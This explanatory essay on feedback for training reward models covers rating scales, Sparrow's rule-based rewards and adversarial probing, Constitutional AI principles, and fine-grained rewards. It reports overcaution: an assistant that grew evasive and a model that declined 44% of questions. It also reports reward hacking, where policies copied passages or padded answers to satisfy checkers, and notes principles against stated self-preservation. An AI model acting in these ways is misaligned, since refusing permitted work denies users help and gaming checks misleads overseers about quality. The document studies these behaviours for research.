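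The published figures offer some evidence that raters' errors carried over from one scale to the other. Each final score is an average of three ratings. With a kappa $\kappa$ of about 0.79, a standard formula for the reliability of such an average gives

$$\frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa} = \frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

If raters' errors on helpfulness were unrelated to their errors on correctness, the correlation between the two averages could not be much above 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.943, so a rater who scored a response lower than the others did on one scale tended to score it lower on the other as well.

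Either a halo effect or careful reading would produce this pattern. If one rater notices an invented date that the other two miss, that rater should take points off for both correctness and helpfulness. The calculation shows that the two scores from one rater are not independent measurements, but it can't distinguish a general impression from a real observation that is relevant to both.

To separate these explanations, a developer could ask one group of raters only about correctness and another only about helpfulness. If the correlation between the groups' averages stayed near 0.92, the two scales would be measuring nearly the same thing in the responses. If it fell well below that, much of the original correlation must have come from having one person fill in both scales. The developer would also have to restrict correctness to factual accuracy, because otherwise the definitions would still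 overlap.

A developer could also edit responses to check whether raters judge each attribute separately. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one in a fluent answer should lower its correctness score but not its coherence score. If the coherence score fell too, raters would be letting one judgment affect the other. The developer could then change a response's style, keep its facts the same, and see whether the correctness score changes.

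Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo ran an experiment close to this reverse test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark several kinds of error in the outputs. Because a model told to sound confident may also make different factual claims, they compared the crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels. Crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors when the wording was assertive.

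This is narrower than a general halo effect, since it concerns one feature of style. But it is directly relevant to attribute ratings, because the responses' wording influenced crowdworkers even when they were answering a specific question about factual errors. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall quality scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but underweighted factuality, so neither kind of rating could replace checking the facts. The HelpSteer3 team later encouraged raters to look up claims with a search engine, which should help with errors that are easy to verify.

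### Ratings from a model

Language models can fill in the same kind of form much more cheaply. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score out of 10. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, many more than the HelpSteer teams could afford to have people rate.

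Some of those overall scores were badly wrong. The data company Argilla sorted the dataset by overall score and noticed that some responses with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques. It found hundreds of such cases and reported the bug, and the dataset's creators later corrected the scores. In its own version of the data, Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the four attribute ratings. Errors like this are easier to find when a dataset includes separate attribute scores, because a program can flag any response with an overall 10 and low marks on every attribute.

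NVIDIA's researchers have been sceptical of model ratings in general. In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to trust GPT-4 annotations that people had not validated. The HelpSteer3 team added that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can only be as good as GPT-4's judgment. They put GPT-4's accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, and noted that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own writing.

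These criticisms come from a company with a competing dataset, and human labels don't always give better results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small reward model trained on UltraFeedback performed close to chance on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons, and equally badly when trained on Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons. The researchers who ran the experiment blamed noisy labels in both datasets.

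Using a model as the rater doesn't remove the halo problem either. A model could give a fluent but false answer high marks for truthfulness and helpfulness for the same reason a person would. Scoring each attribute in a separate request would prevent the model from seeing its earlier scores, but the response would still make the same general impression.

### Choosing between responses on each attribute

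*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, four annotators, some with relevant expertise, judged which response was more helpful, which was more truthful, which was more harmless, and which they preferred overall.

This design avoids some of the problems with the 0-to-4 scales. Annotators can rank responses that would get equal scores, and an annotator who is harsh on everything doesn't distort the result. Collecting an overall preference alongside the others also lets researchers study how people trade the attributes off. For example, they can take pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other more helpful, and count how often people chose each one overall.

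A halo effect can still occur when people compare responses attribute by attribute. A person who has decided that the first response is better may choose it on every attribute. If the attribute preferences nearly always match the overall preference, the extra questions add little information, whether the cause is a halo effect or a real association between the attributes.

### The return to overall preferences in HelpSteer3

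The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset contains more than 40,000 pairs of responses, labelled with overall preferences by over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. It includes specialist work in science and programming, and prompts in 13 languages other than English. The labels range from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better".

Before choosing, annotators still scored each response on the five HelpSteer scales, which now ran from 1 to 5. The guidelines put helpfulness last and define it as a summary of the other scales plus any relevant quality not covered by those scales. As with any overall question, annotators can use it to account for problems that nobody anticipated. But this definition makes a high correlation between helpfulness and the other scores harder to interpret, because annotators were supposed to base helpfulness partly on those scores.

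The guidelines tie the final choice closely to those scores. "Slightly better" corresponds to a helpfulness difference of at most one point, "better" to one or two points, and "much better" to two or more. After helpfulness, raters were to consider correctness and then coherence. They were normally not to weigh verbosity or complexity directly unless the responses were otherwise tied, and if they considered two responses equal, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. An overall preference in this dataset therefore partly reflects a written procedure, unlike the freer judgments of PRISM participants.

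Words about verbosity appear in 31.2% of raters' explanations, which suggests that they treated length as more than a tie-breaker. Some of these mentions are probably complaints about missing detail, which fall under correctness in the guidelines. The share was 38.0% in the programming tasks, where the instructions specifically mentioned whether the code had enough comments.

Wang and colleagues justify collecting human preferences by noting that no program can check the answer to tasks such as writing an engaging story. That reason applies equally to overall preferences and attribute scores. Their 2024 work suggests why they might have favoured asking for an overall preference. Five-point scales had missed some differences between responses, and a reward model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than one trained on all five scores. Using a single score also meant they didn't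 have to weight scores that might conflict.

The separate scores may still have improved the preferences. Scoring five scales first makes raters consider accuracy and clarity before choosing, and perhaps reduces the influence of first impressions. It could also have the opposite effect if raters pick a favourite early and fill in the scales to match. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of raters the same pairs of responses, with errors planted in some, and have only one group score the scales before choosing.

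## Asking raters about one rule at a time

Even a single HelpSteer scale, such as correctness, covers several things. Raters can answer much narrower questions, such as whether an assistant gave medical advice. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used such questions to train Sparrow in 2022, and tested whether a list of specific rules gave better data than one general question about harm.

### Sparrow's rules and rating tasks

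Sparrow is a research model that DeepMind built from Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. It can search the web and show an excerpt from a page alongside its answer. Its 23 short rules forbid stereotypes, threats, insults, claims to be human, and medical, legal or financial advice, among other things. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the team wrote the rules after studying research on harmful language and consulting experts, and considered them preliminary.

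Data about the rules came from a task called adversarial probing. A paid participant received one rule and tried to make the model break it in conversation. The participant then judged whether the model had broken the rule, using a graded scale with an "unsure" option. For analysis, the team dropped the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow".

Violations are rare in ordinary conversation, so a team would have to rate a great many ordinary conversations to find enough examples. Probing for violations produces examples faster, but people who have spent several minutes trying to provoke a violation may be too ready to see one. Each judgment also covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't record which reply broke the rule.

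In a separate task, participants gave overall preferences. They saw four possible next replies in a conversation, two with web evidence and two without, and chose the best. Before choosing, they answered a few narrower questions about each reply, including whether it was plausible and, if it came with evidence, whether the evidence supported it.

The team asked about support because raters can usually tell whether a quoted passage backs up an answer, but often lack the knowledge to judge whether the answer is true. Raters found 78% of the final model's evidence-based answers to factual questions both plausible and supported. An answer can pass this test and still be wrong if the web page is wrong, so some of the researchers also fact-checked a separate set of ordinary conversations. They judged 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% for a version of Chinchilla that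 had instructions for dialogue but no further training or web search.

### A reward model that takes the rule as input

Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model on the overall preferences and another on the rule judgments. The rule reward model takes a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimates the probability that the assistant broke that rule at any point:

$$r(x, y) = P(\text{rule } y \text{ broken in conversation } x)$$

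The team wrote each training example as a question with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. If raters had judged that the assistant broke the rule, training made "Yes" more likely. To check a conversation against several rules, the team ran the same model with a different rule each time.

The reward model receives the rule as part of its input, so it can use what Chinchilla learned in its original training, where words such as "insult" and "legal advice" appeared many times. Examples for one rule can also help it with similar rules. The team chose this format because it worked well with small amounts of data. A more obvious design, with a separate output for each rule, would have to learn from the labels alone what each output stood for.

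A developer can also write a new rule and get a score for it immediately. The experiment described below doesn't show how accurate that score would be, because the same rules were used for training and testing.

### Specific rules against a general question

For the main comparison, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with the dialogue version of Chinchilla, which had not yet been trained on the rules. They gave the model one of two prompts at random, one of which made it more likely to misbehave. In 538 conversations, participants tried to make the model break a specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against statements that could be considered harmful. The instructions for the general rule listed the specific harm rules as examples.

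Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule, including the general one. Two people independently rated each conversation on each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules for the same conversation, to avoid fatigue. This is expensive because 18 rules require 36 judgments per conversation, compared with two for a single general question. The team did it only for this experiment.

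Participants who targeted a specific rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it than participants who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially large for rules that people seldom thought to test, such as the one against financial advice, even though these were on their list. A developer who has too few examples for one rule can therefore get more by asking participants to target that rule. This result doesn't show that targeting a rule makes people any better at judging whether it was violated.

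#### Agreement between raters

To compare the two kinds of judgment, the team combined the ratings for the specific harm rules into a single answer to whether the assistant had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha for that answer was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59). For the general harm rule, on the same conversations, it was 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46).

Neither figure is high. If about half of the answers were "break", two raters would have disagreed on 23.5% of conversations at an alpha of 0.53 and on 31.5% at an alpha of 0.37. The specific rules would then have reduced disagreement by about a quarter.

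Raters probably agree more about a specific rule than about harm in general because "harmful" means different things to different people. One rater may think any medical advice from a chatbot is harmful, while another objects only to dangerous advice. With a rule against medical advice, the developer has already made that decision for them. Raters could therefore agree perfectly on whether a response breaks the rule, even if many of them think the rule is bad.

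Merging the answers may also have raised agreement, because the specific rules gave raters several chances to notice the same problem. An abusive remark, for example, could break the rules on insults, threats and stereotypes. If each rater notices such a remark 70% of the time, two raters who each answer one question will agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If two overlapping rules give each rater two independent chances to notice it, each rater will notice it 91% of the time, and their merged answers will agree 84% of the time.

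Asking more questions also produces more false alarms, which would lower agreement, so the net effect is uncertain. The limit of five rules per person also complicates the comparison, because several people probably contributed to each merged answer. A fairer test would ask the same number of people the general question and merge their answers in the same way.

#### Two classifiers

The team then tested whether specific labels made a better reward model. They split the 538 conversations that had targeted a specific rule, with their rule-specific ratings, into 70% for training and 30% for testing. A conversation counted as breaking a rule if either rater thought so.

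The rule reward model and the general classifier both had to predict whether raters had found any violation in a conversation. The rule reward model learned from the separate labels, and the team used its highest probability across all the rules as the prediction. The general classifier learned from a single label for each conversation, which was "unsafe" if the assistant had broken any rule. The table shows the AUC for each model. The numbers of conversations follow from the 70% split.

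| Training data | Rule reward model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 377 conversations) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half (about 188 conversations) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule reward model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data is useful when collecting it exposes people to abusive or disturbing text.

But the two models differed in more than their labels. The general classifier used a new linear layer to turn Chinchilla's internal representation into a score, instead of receiving a rule as text and answering "Yes" or "No". It therefore had to learn what "unsafe" meant from a few hundred examples. This difference, rather than what the raters were asked, may explain some of the gap. A control would be a model that receives the general rule as text, answers "Yes" or "No", and is trained on the merged labels.

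The general classifier's labels also came from the same specific ratings as the rule reward model's, not from answers to the general question. The experiment therefore shows how much worse a model does when specific labels are merged before training. It doesn't show how well a model would do with labels from raters asked only about harm in general. Raters agreed less on the general question, so those labels would probably have been noisier, but collecting them would have taken far fewer judgments. A developer with a fixed budget could have used the savings to rate many more conversations.

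The test set was also small, with about 161 conversations. If half of them contained a violation, each AUC would have a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The gap of 0.08 is large enough to take seriously, especially since the gap on half of the data was in the same direction, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Harms that no rule covered

Asking the general question revealed kinds of harm that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues report such harm in at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule. All 19 involved misinformation or information that is dangerous to reveal. (Elsewhere they give the total as 540; the larger figure may include conversations they left out of the re-rating. The share is about 3.5% either way.)

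Participants had a list of specific harms in front of them during these conversations. Without it, they might have explored more widely and pushed the share above 3.5%. A reward model trained only on the specific rules would have no label for any of these 19 cases, however many more conversations the team collected. The classifier comparison couldn't detect this weakness because it counted only breaches of the listed rules as violations.

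The team suggests using the general rule to find new specific ones. Raters would keep answering a catch-all question, and the developer would write a new rule whenever the same kind of complaint recurred. As the list grew, checking every rule would take more work. Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that the long-term goal was to scale to many more rules, probably by arranging them in a hierarchy with detailed rules under general ones. Another person quoted in the article objected that a fixed rule may be right in most cases but miss rare, sensitive ones.

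### What the rules changed in training

To find out whether using the rule scores in training produced a better assistant, Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of the model with web evidence switched off. They rewarded some versions only for giving preferred responses and others for following the rules as well. They also varied whether the training conversations included hostile prompts, written by people or by another language model.

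Training on preference alone made people like the responses much more, but it also made the model break the rules more often under probing. Adding either the rule reward or hostile prompts lowered the violation rate. The version with both had the lowest rate, and people still clearly preferred its responses to the original model's.

The increase in violations is some of the clearest evidence that an overall choice can leave out something the developer cares about, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to harmful responses. Many of the participants who chose between replies had never done a rule task and may not have known that the rules existed. The preferences also came mostly from ordinary conversations, which contained little harm to object to. So the comparison mixes the effect of asking a specific question with the effect of asking it about conversations full of violations.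 Hostile prompts reduced violations even without the rule reward, which suggests that the preference scores contained some information about harm.

The final version of Sparrow also generated eight candidate replies at a time and used the two reward models to choose among them. When participants tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. These rates cover 18 of the 23 rules. They depend on how skilled and persistent the participants were, and they are not estimates for ordinary use.

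#### Rules that did not improve

Violations fell for most rules, but Glaese and colleagues found no improvement for the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. They offer several possible explanations, each of which suggests a practical problem with collecting judgments rule by rule.

The team had less data for all five of these rules because participants could skip any rule they found upsetting, and the team limited how much data it collected on sensitive topics. This was a reasonable way to treat the participants, but it left some of the most unpleasant behaviour with the fewest labels. When a developer asks one question about harm, every label helps somewhat with every kind of harm. With separate rules, a shortage on one rule is easier to see but also more likely to matter.

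The two rewards probably conflicted on medical questions. Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support its advice, and participants in the preference task liked well-supported answers. If they didn't know about the rule, they had no reason to mark such an answer down. They may have been right to prefer it, since a sourced answer to a medical question can be more useful than a refusal. In that case the problem is the rule or its weight, and more labels won't solve it.

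#### Patterns across many responses

Some problems are visible only across many conversations. An assistant asked 100 times for an example of a notable scientist might name a man 95 times. The answers together show a bias, but each one follows the rule against stereotypes, and a careful rater would mark it as compliant.

Glaese and colleagues looked for such patterns with standard tests in which one answer fits a stereotype and another goes against it. Their score runs from −1 (the model always goes against the stereotype) to 1 (it always follows it). On Winogender, which tests how a model works out whom a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 0.06 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 afterwards. On BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, the average score for questions with too little information to answer rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of the 11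 categories. On the harder part of a third test, Winobias, the model was about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer matched the stereotype, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The increases are small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the rule reward, the preference reward or something else in the training caused them. But they occurred in a model trained with a rule against stereotypes. Overall preference judgments have the same limitation, because a rater who compares two responses also sees only one conversation at a time. A developer has to measure many responses together to catch this kind of bias.

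### Specific and general principles for a model judge

Anthropic later ran a cleaner comparison of specific and general instructions, but with a language model as the judge. In its Constitutional AI method, a model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle, and its choices train a reward model. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote four principles against each of five tendencies in a model: stating a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication; taking risks; and insisting on an identity of its own. They trained one reward model on the judge's choices under these principles. They trained a second on the judge's choices between the same responses under principles about what is best for humanity.

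Only the principles differed, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Sparrow's classifiers. The team tested both reward models on questions with one risky and one harmless answer, covering nine traits related to the original five. The specific principles did only slightly better on average, and for some traits there was almost no difference. The general principles did worst on self-identity, where the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. This may be because the connection between an AI system's claims about its identity and the good of humanity is less obvious.

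Specific principles help with the harms they list, but the general principles did better on harms the specific ones hadn't mentioned. When the team tested the reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons of ordinary harmful responses, such as toxic or unethical ones, the models trained on general principles beat the best one trained on specific principles. This fits what Sparrow's participants found with the general harm rule.

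On the nine traits, the general principles worked well only for the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023, so this is probably less of a constraint now.

Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward based only on the general principles, with no human data on helpfulness in the reward model, and it became evasive after about 250 training steps. A second assistant, whose reward model had also learned from people's helpfulness choices, did not become evasive. Sparrow's developers had combined rules with preferences for a similar reason, since an assistant that refuses every request never breaks a rule against harm.

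The general principle still needs interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to detect before release. Sparrow's raters interpreted "harmful" in different ways, and the alpha of 0.37 made their disagreement visible. A single model judge gives only one interpretation, and its consistency can make a contested question look settled.

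### Later uses of rule-by-rule labels

Language models now make many of the kinds of yes-or-no judgments that Sparrow's participants made. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an OpenAI method that breaks the desired behaviour into propositions, such as "the response contains judgmental language criticising the user's request". A grader model uses a description of the policy and some examples to estimate the probability that each proposition is true. Separate rules then determine how responses to a given prompt should be ranked. This separates the factual question of what a response contains from the question of whether that behaviour is desirable, two questions that Sparrow's raters had to answer as one.

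OpenAI's team had to revise the grader's instructions repeatedly, and which model they used as the grader made a large difference. They chose one trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

In a long list of rules, many will be irrelevant to any given response. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports this problem with asking Llama 3 70B whether responses followed each rule. Given a rule about animal protection and a response about cybercrime, the model had no sensible way to choose between "Yes" and "No". The paper adds a third option, "Irrelevant", and uses the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No" as the score. If the model gives 0.04 to "Yes", 0.02 to "No" and 0.94 to "Irrelevant", the score is 0.02, close to neutral. With only two options and the same relative preference, "Yes" would get 0.67, and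 the response would earn credit for following an irrelevant rule.

Sparrow's idea of giving the rule to the reward model as text has also spread beyond safety. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes a written principle, a prompt and several responses, and scores how well each response follows the principle. A principle can combine several criteria and set priorities among them. The model is meant to work with principles it has never seen, which Sparrow's experiment didn't test. The project includes a benchmark to test this.

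Human labels remain useful for checking such models. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on yes-or-no principles, built a test set from unpublished annotations from the HelpSteer3 project. Three annotators had marked whether each response contained incorrect information, left out something important, repeated itself and so on. *RLBFF* kept a label only if all three agreed, and then kept only pairs in which one response satisfied the principle and the other didn't, which left 487 test cases.

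Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on 52% of the responses, and 98.5% of those labels will be correct. But the remaining 48% will include most of the hard cases. A reward model could do well on a test that uses only the agreed labels and still be poor at judging borderline responses.

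*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, extended Sparrow's targeted probing by generating instructions from adjustable settings, so that the people attacking a model would cover a wider range of risks. For harms to a particular demographic group, it used annotators from that group, whose ratings were more sensitive. It treated disagreement between annotators as useful information and added an arbitration step that took their different views into account. This seems better suited than a unanimity rule to harms like stereotyping, where one annotator may recognise an insult that the others have never encountered.

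## Marking each error by type and place

Sparrow's raters recorded which rule the assistant had broken in a conversation, but not which sentence broke it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), raters highlighted each faulty stretch of an answer and labelled the kind of error. Training then rewarded or penalised the policy for each part of the answer separately. The team called this method Fine-Grained RLHF.

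The method splits an overall judgment by attribute, for example by scoring factual accuracy separately from relevance. It also splits the judgment by location, scoring each sentence separately from the rest of the response. A developer can use either split without the other.

| | One reward for the whole response | A reward for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| **One score** | Ordinary RLHF on overall preferences | A toxicity score after each sentence |
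| **Several attribute scores** | Sparrow's preference and rule scores | Fine-Grained RLHF |

### Three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues worked with factual questions that have more than one possible answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a year in which the office changed hands. The policy was T5-large, a small model by today's standards, which answered each question from supplied Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned it on human-written answers to 1,000 of the 3,853 training questions, then had crowdworkers mark errors in its answers to the other 2,853.

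| Error | Unit that gets a reward | Reward before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence (sentences split at commas and semicolons) | +1 or −1 |
| A claim that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score with no fixed range |

The units depend partly on what the workers could agree on. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom highlighted exactly the same words. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence had a relevance error, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was incomplete. Corrected for chance using the error rates in the training labels, these figures give kappas of roughly 0.66, 0.8 and 0.6. Workers couldn't highlight missing information in the answer, so they marked the passage sentences that contained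 it.

Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%. The second figure understates how often the policy got facts wrong, because workers did not check the facts in spans they had already marked as irrelevant.

### From marks to rewards

The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward for token $t$ is

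$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that the reward model for error type $k$ gives to segment $j$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that error type. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 if token $t$ is the last one in the segment and 0 otherwise, so the policy receives each reward when it finishes the segment. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy. It compares the probabilities the current and initial policies give to token $a_t$, given the text so far, $s_t$.

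The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the question about Canada like this: "Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, and he was born in Nova Scotia. Arthur Meighen then held the office until 1926." Borden's birthplace is irrelevant, and Meighen in fact lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. If the reward models detect both errors and the completeness score is 0.2, the rewards before the penalty are as follows.

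| The policy has just written | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... until July 1920," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| "... in Nova Scotia." | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| "... until 1926." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

Every other token gets zero. The penalty applies to all of them, but it is usually small. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the penalty is about 0.05 for a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

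The three rewards add up to 0.36. If the policy received that total only at the end, and it was more than expected, training would tend to make the whole answer more probable, including the false claim about Meighen. Separate rewards let the algorithm learn that the second sentence did worse than the first. The algorithm still gives earlier words part of the credit for later rewards, because they affect what comes later. With the team's settings, and no other discounting, an unexpected reward 20 tokens later counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

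### Testing location alone

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with toxicity as the only attribute. They trained GPT-2 large to continue pieces of web text that tend to provoke toxic output, and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of human labels. One version of the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward.

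If the toxicity of a text is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.5 after three, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the toxicity of the complete text with its sign reversed. The intermediate scores cancel in this way for any text, so the total rewards under the two schemes differ only by a constant. The schemes otherwise differ only in when the policy receives the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of location unusually well.

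The team generated four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged over the prompts. The result was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward for the whole text and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Training with sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer steps and produced more fluent text, with a perplexity of 9.77 compared with 11.75. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, so lower usually means more fluent.)

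The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards, and a weaker penalty allows a larger drop in toxicity. However, the team chose these settings to give the two versions similar fluency, and the version with sentence rewards still scored better on both measures. The texts had at most 48 tokens, so there was little to localise. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores. The result is good evidence for localised feedback on short texts, but not for splitting attributes, since both versions had only one.

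### Marked errors against overall preferences

The question-answering experiment compared Fine-Grained RLHF with training on overall preferences from the same group of workers. For preferences, workers saw four answers to each question and judged all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. They were supposed to consider every error they could find but didn't have to mark any. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question and paid an average of $1.65, or $16.50 an hour.

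The automatic results on the 948 test questions were as follows.

| Model | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores come from the same three reward models that trained the Fine-Grained RLHF policy, which gives it an advantage. But when workers marked errors in answers to 200 of the test questions, they found differences in the same direction. Fine-Grained RLHF produced the fewest factual errors, and training on overall preferences increased relevance errors. Workers judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answer more complete than the one it was compared with in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. By the automatic measure, the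 relevance reward seems to have kept relevance errors from rising as the other two rewards led the policy to include more content, but it didn't reduce them.

Workers also said which answer was better overall. They chose the Fine-Grained RLHF answer in 30.5% of cases (61) and the preference-trained answer in 24.5% (49), and called the rest ties. If coin tosses had decided the cases that weren't ties, a gap at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time. So the experiment found clear improvements on the attributes the team had defined, but no clear difference in overall preference. That is still a respectable result for Fine-Grained RLHF, because its reward models were not trained on overall preferences.

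#### What differed between the two methods

The preference reward model matched workers' choices on only 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The completeness model, which was also trained on pairs, reached 70.9% with fewer than half as many (6,821 compared with 14,981). Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective than judgments about one kind of error.

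The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because a program, rather than people, labeled the completeness pairs. After marking the errors in an answer, workers wrote a corrected version. The program found the passage sentences that the corrected version drew on, then labeled pairs of other answers by how well each one covered those sentences. A program applies its rule consistently, so its labels are probably easier to predict than people's choices. The corrections also gave Fine-Grained RLHF information that the preference method didn't have.

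The methods differed in several other ways. Workers marked errors in one answer per question but compared four answers per question for preference training. The penalty coefficient was 0.3 for Fine-Grained RLHF and 0.2 for preference training. The team also searched for good weights for the three rewards, while the single preference reward had none to tune. These differences aren't unfair, but because of them the experiment can't show that the gains came from splitting by attribute or by location.

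Two more versions of the experiment would have helped. The team could have measured the effect of location by keeping the three reward models but giving their total reward at the end of the answer. They could have measured the effect of attributes by having workers highlight faulty text without saying what was wrong with it. The experiment does show that, for this task and a small model, marking errors was the better use of the six minutes a worker had for each question.

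### Changing the weights

With separate reward models, a developer can train different assistants from the same labels. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
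| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Halving the weight made answers more complete, more accurate and 46% longer, but less relevant. The team read 30 random examples and found this pattern in 24 of them.

The reward formula may explain why. Rewards add up over the answer, so the policy can gain by writing more. Suppose it adds a true two-clause sentence from the passages, and both clauses are irrelevant. The sentence gets 0.5 for its facts and loses the relevance weight for each clause. The net reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2, so the padding raises the total reward only at the lowest weight. If the sentence has only one clause, it raises the total at all three weights.

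Removing the relevance reward altogether had a much larger effect. On the development questions, which the team used for checks during the project, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factual reward, the policy answered briefly and directly but made up more facts, and the share of sentences with no factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information.

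The rewards also conflicted during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. Only the factual reward increased throughout. Some conflict is unavoidable because an answer that includes everything relevant will tend to include some things that aren't. The reward weights determine how the policy balances the two, and the team chose its main weights by trying a grid of values.

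### Location with newer models

More recent work has isolated the effect of location better. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied passages. Some of the training questions came from the same collection that Wu and colleagues had used. The only attribute was whether the passages supported each sentence of the answer, as judged by an automatic checker. One version of the training used the share of supported sentences as a single reward for the whole answer, while another gave each sentence its own reward.

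Pham and colleagues used a separate judge model to measure errors among the sentences that a model had written itself rather than copied. Sentence rewards gave a lower error rate than the whole-answer reward on three of the four models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 4.7% before training, 3.9% with the whole-answer reward and 3.1% with sentence rewards. The whole-answer reward gave the lower rate on Qwen3.5-4B, but that model then declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 4% under sentence rewards. Part of the reason may be that a model can raise its share of supported sentences by leaving out doubtful ones.

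Models trained with sentence rewards still exploited the checker by copying from the passages. A copied sentence is almost certain to be supported, so copying is a safe way to earn the reward. All four models copied more than before training, and the copied share of Llama-3.2-3B's text rose from 40% to 50%.

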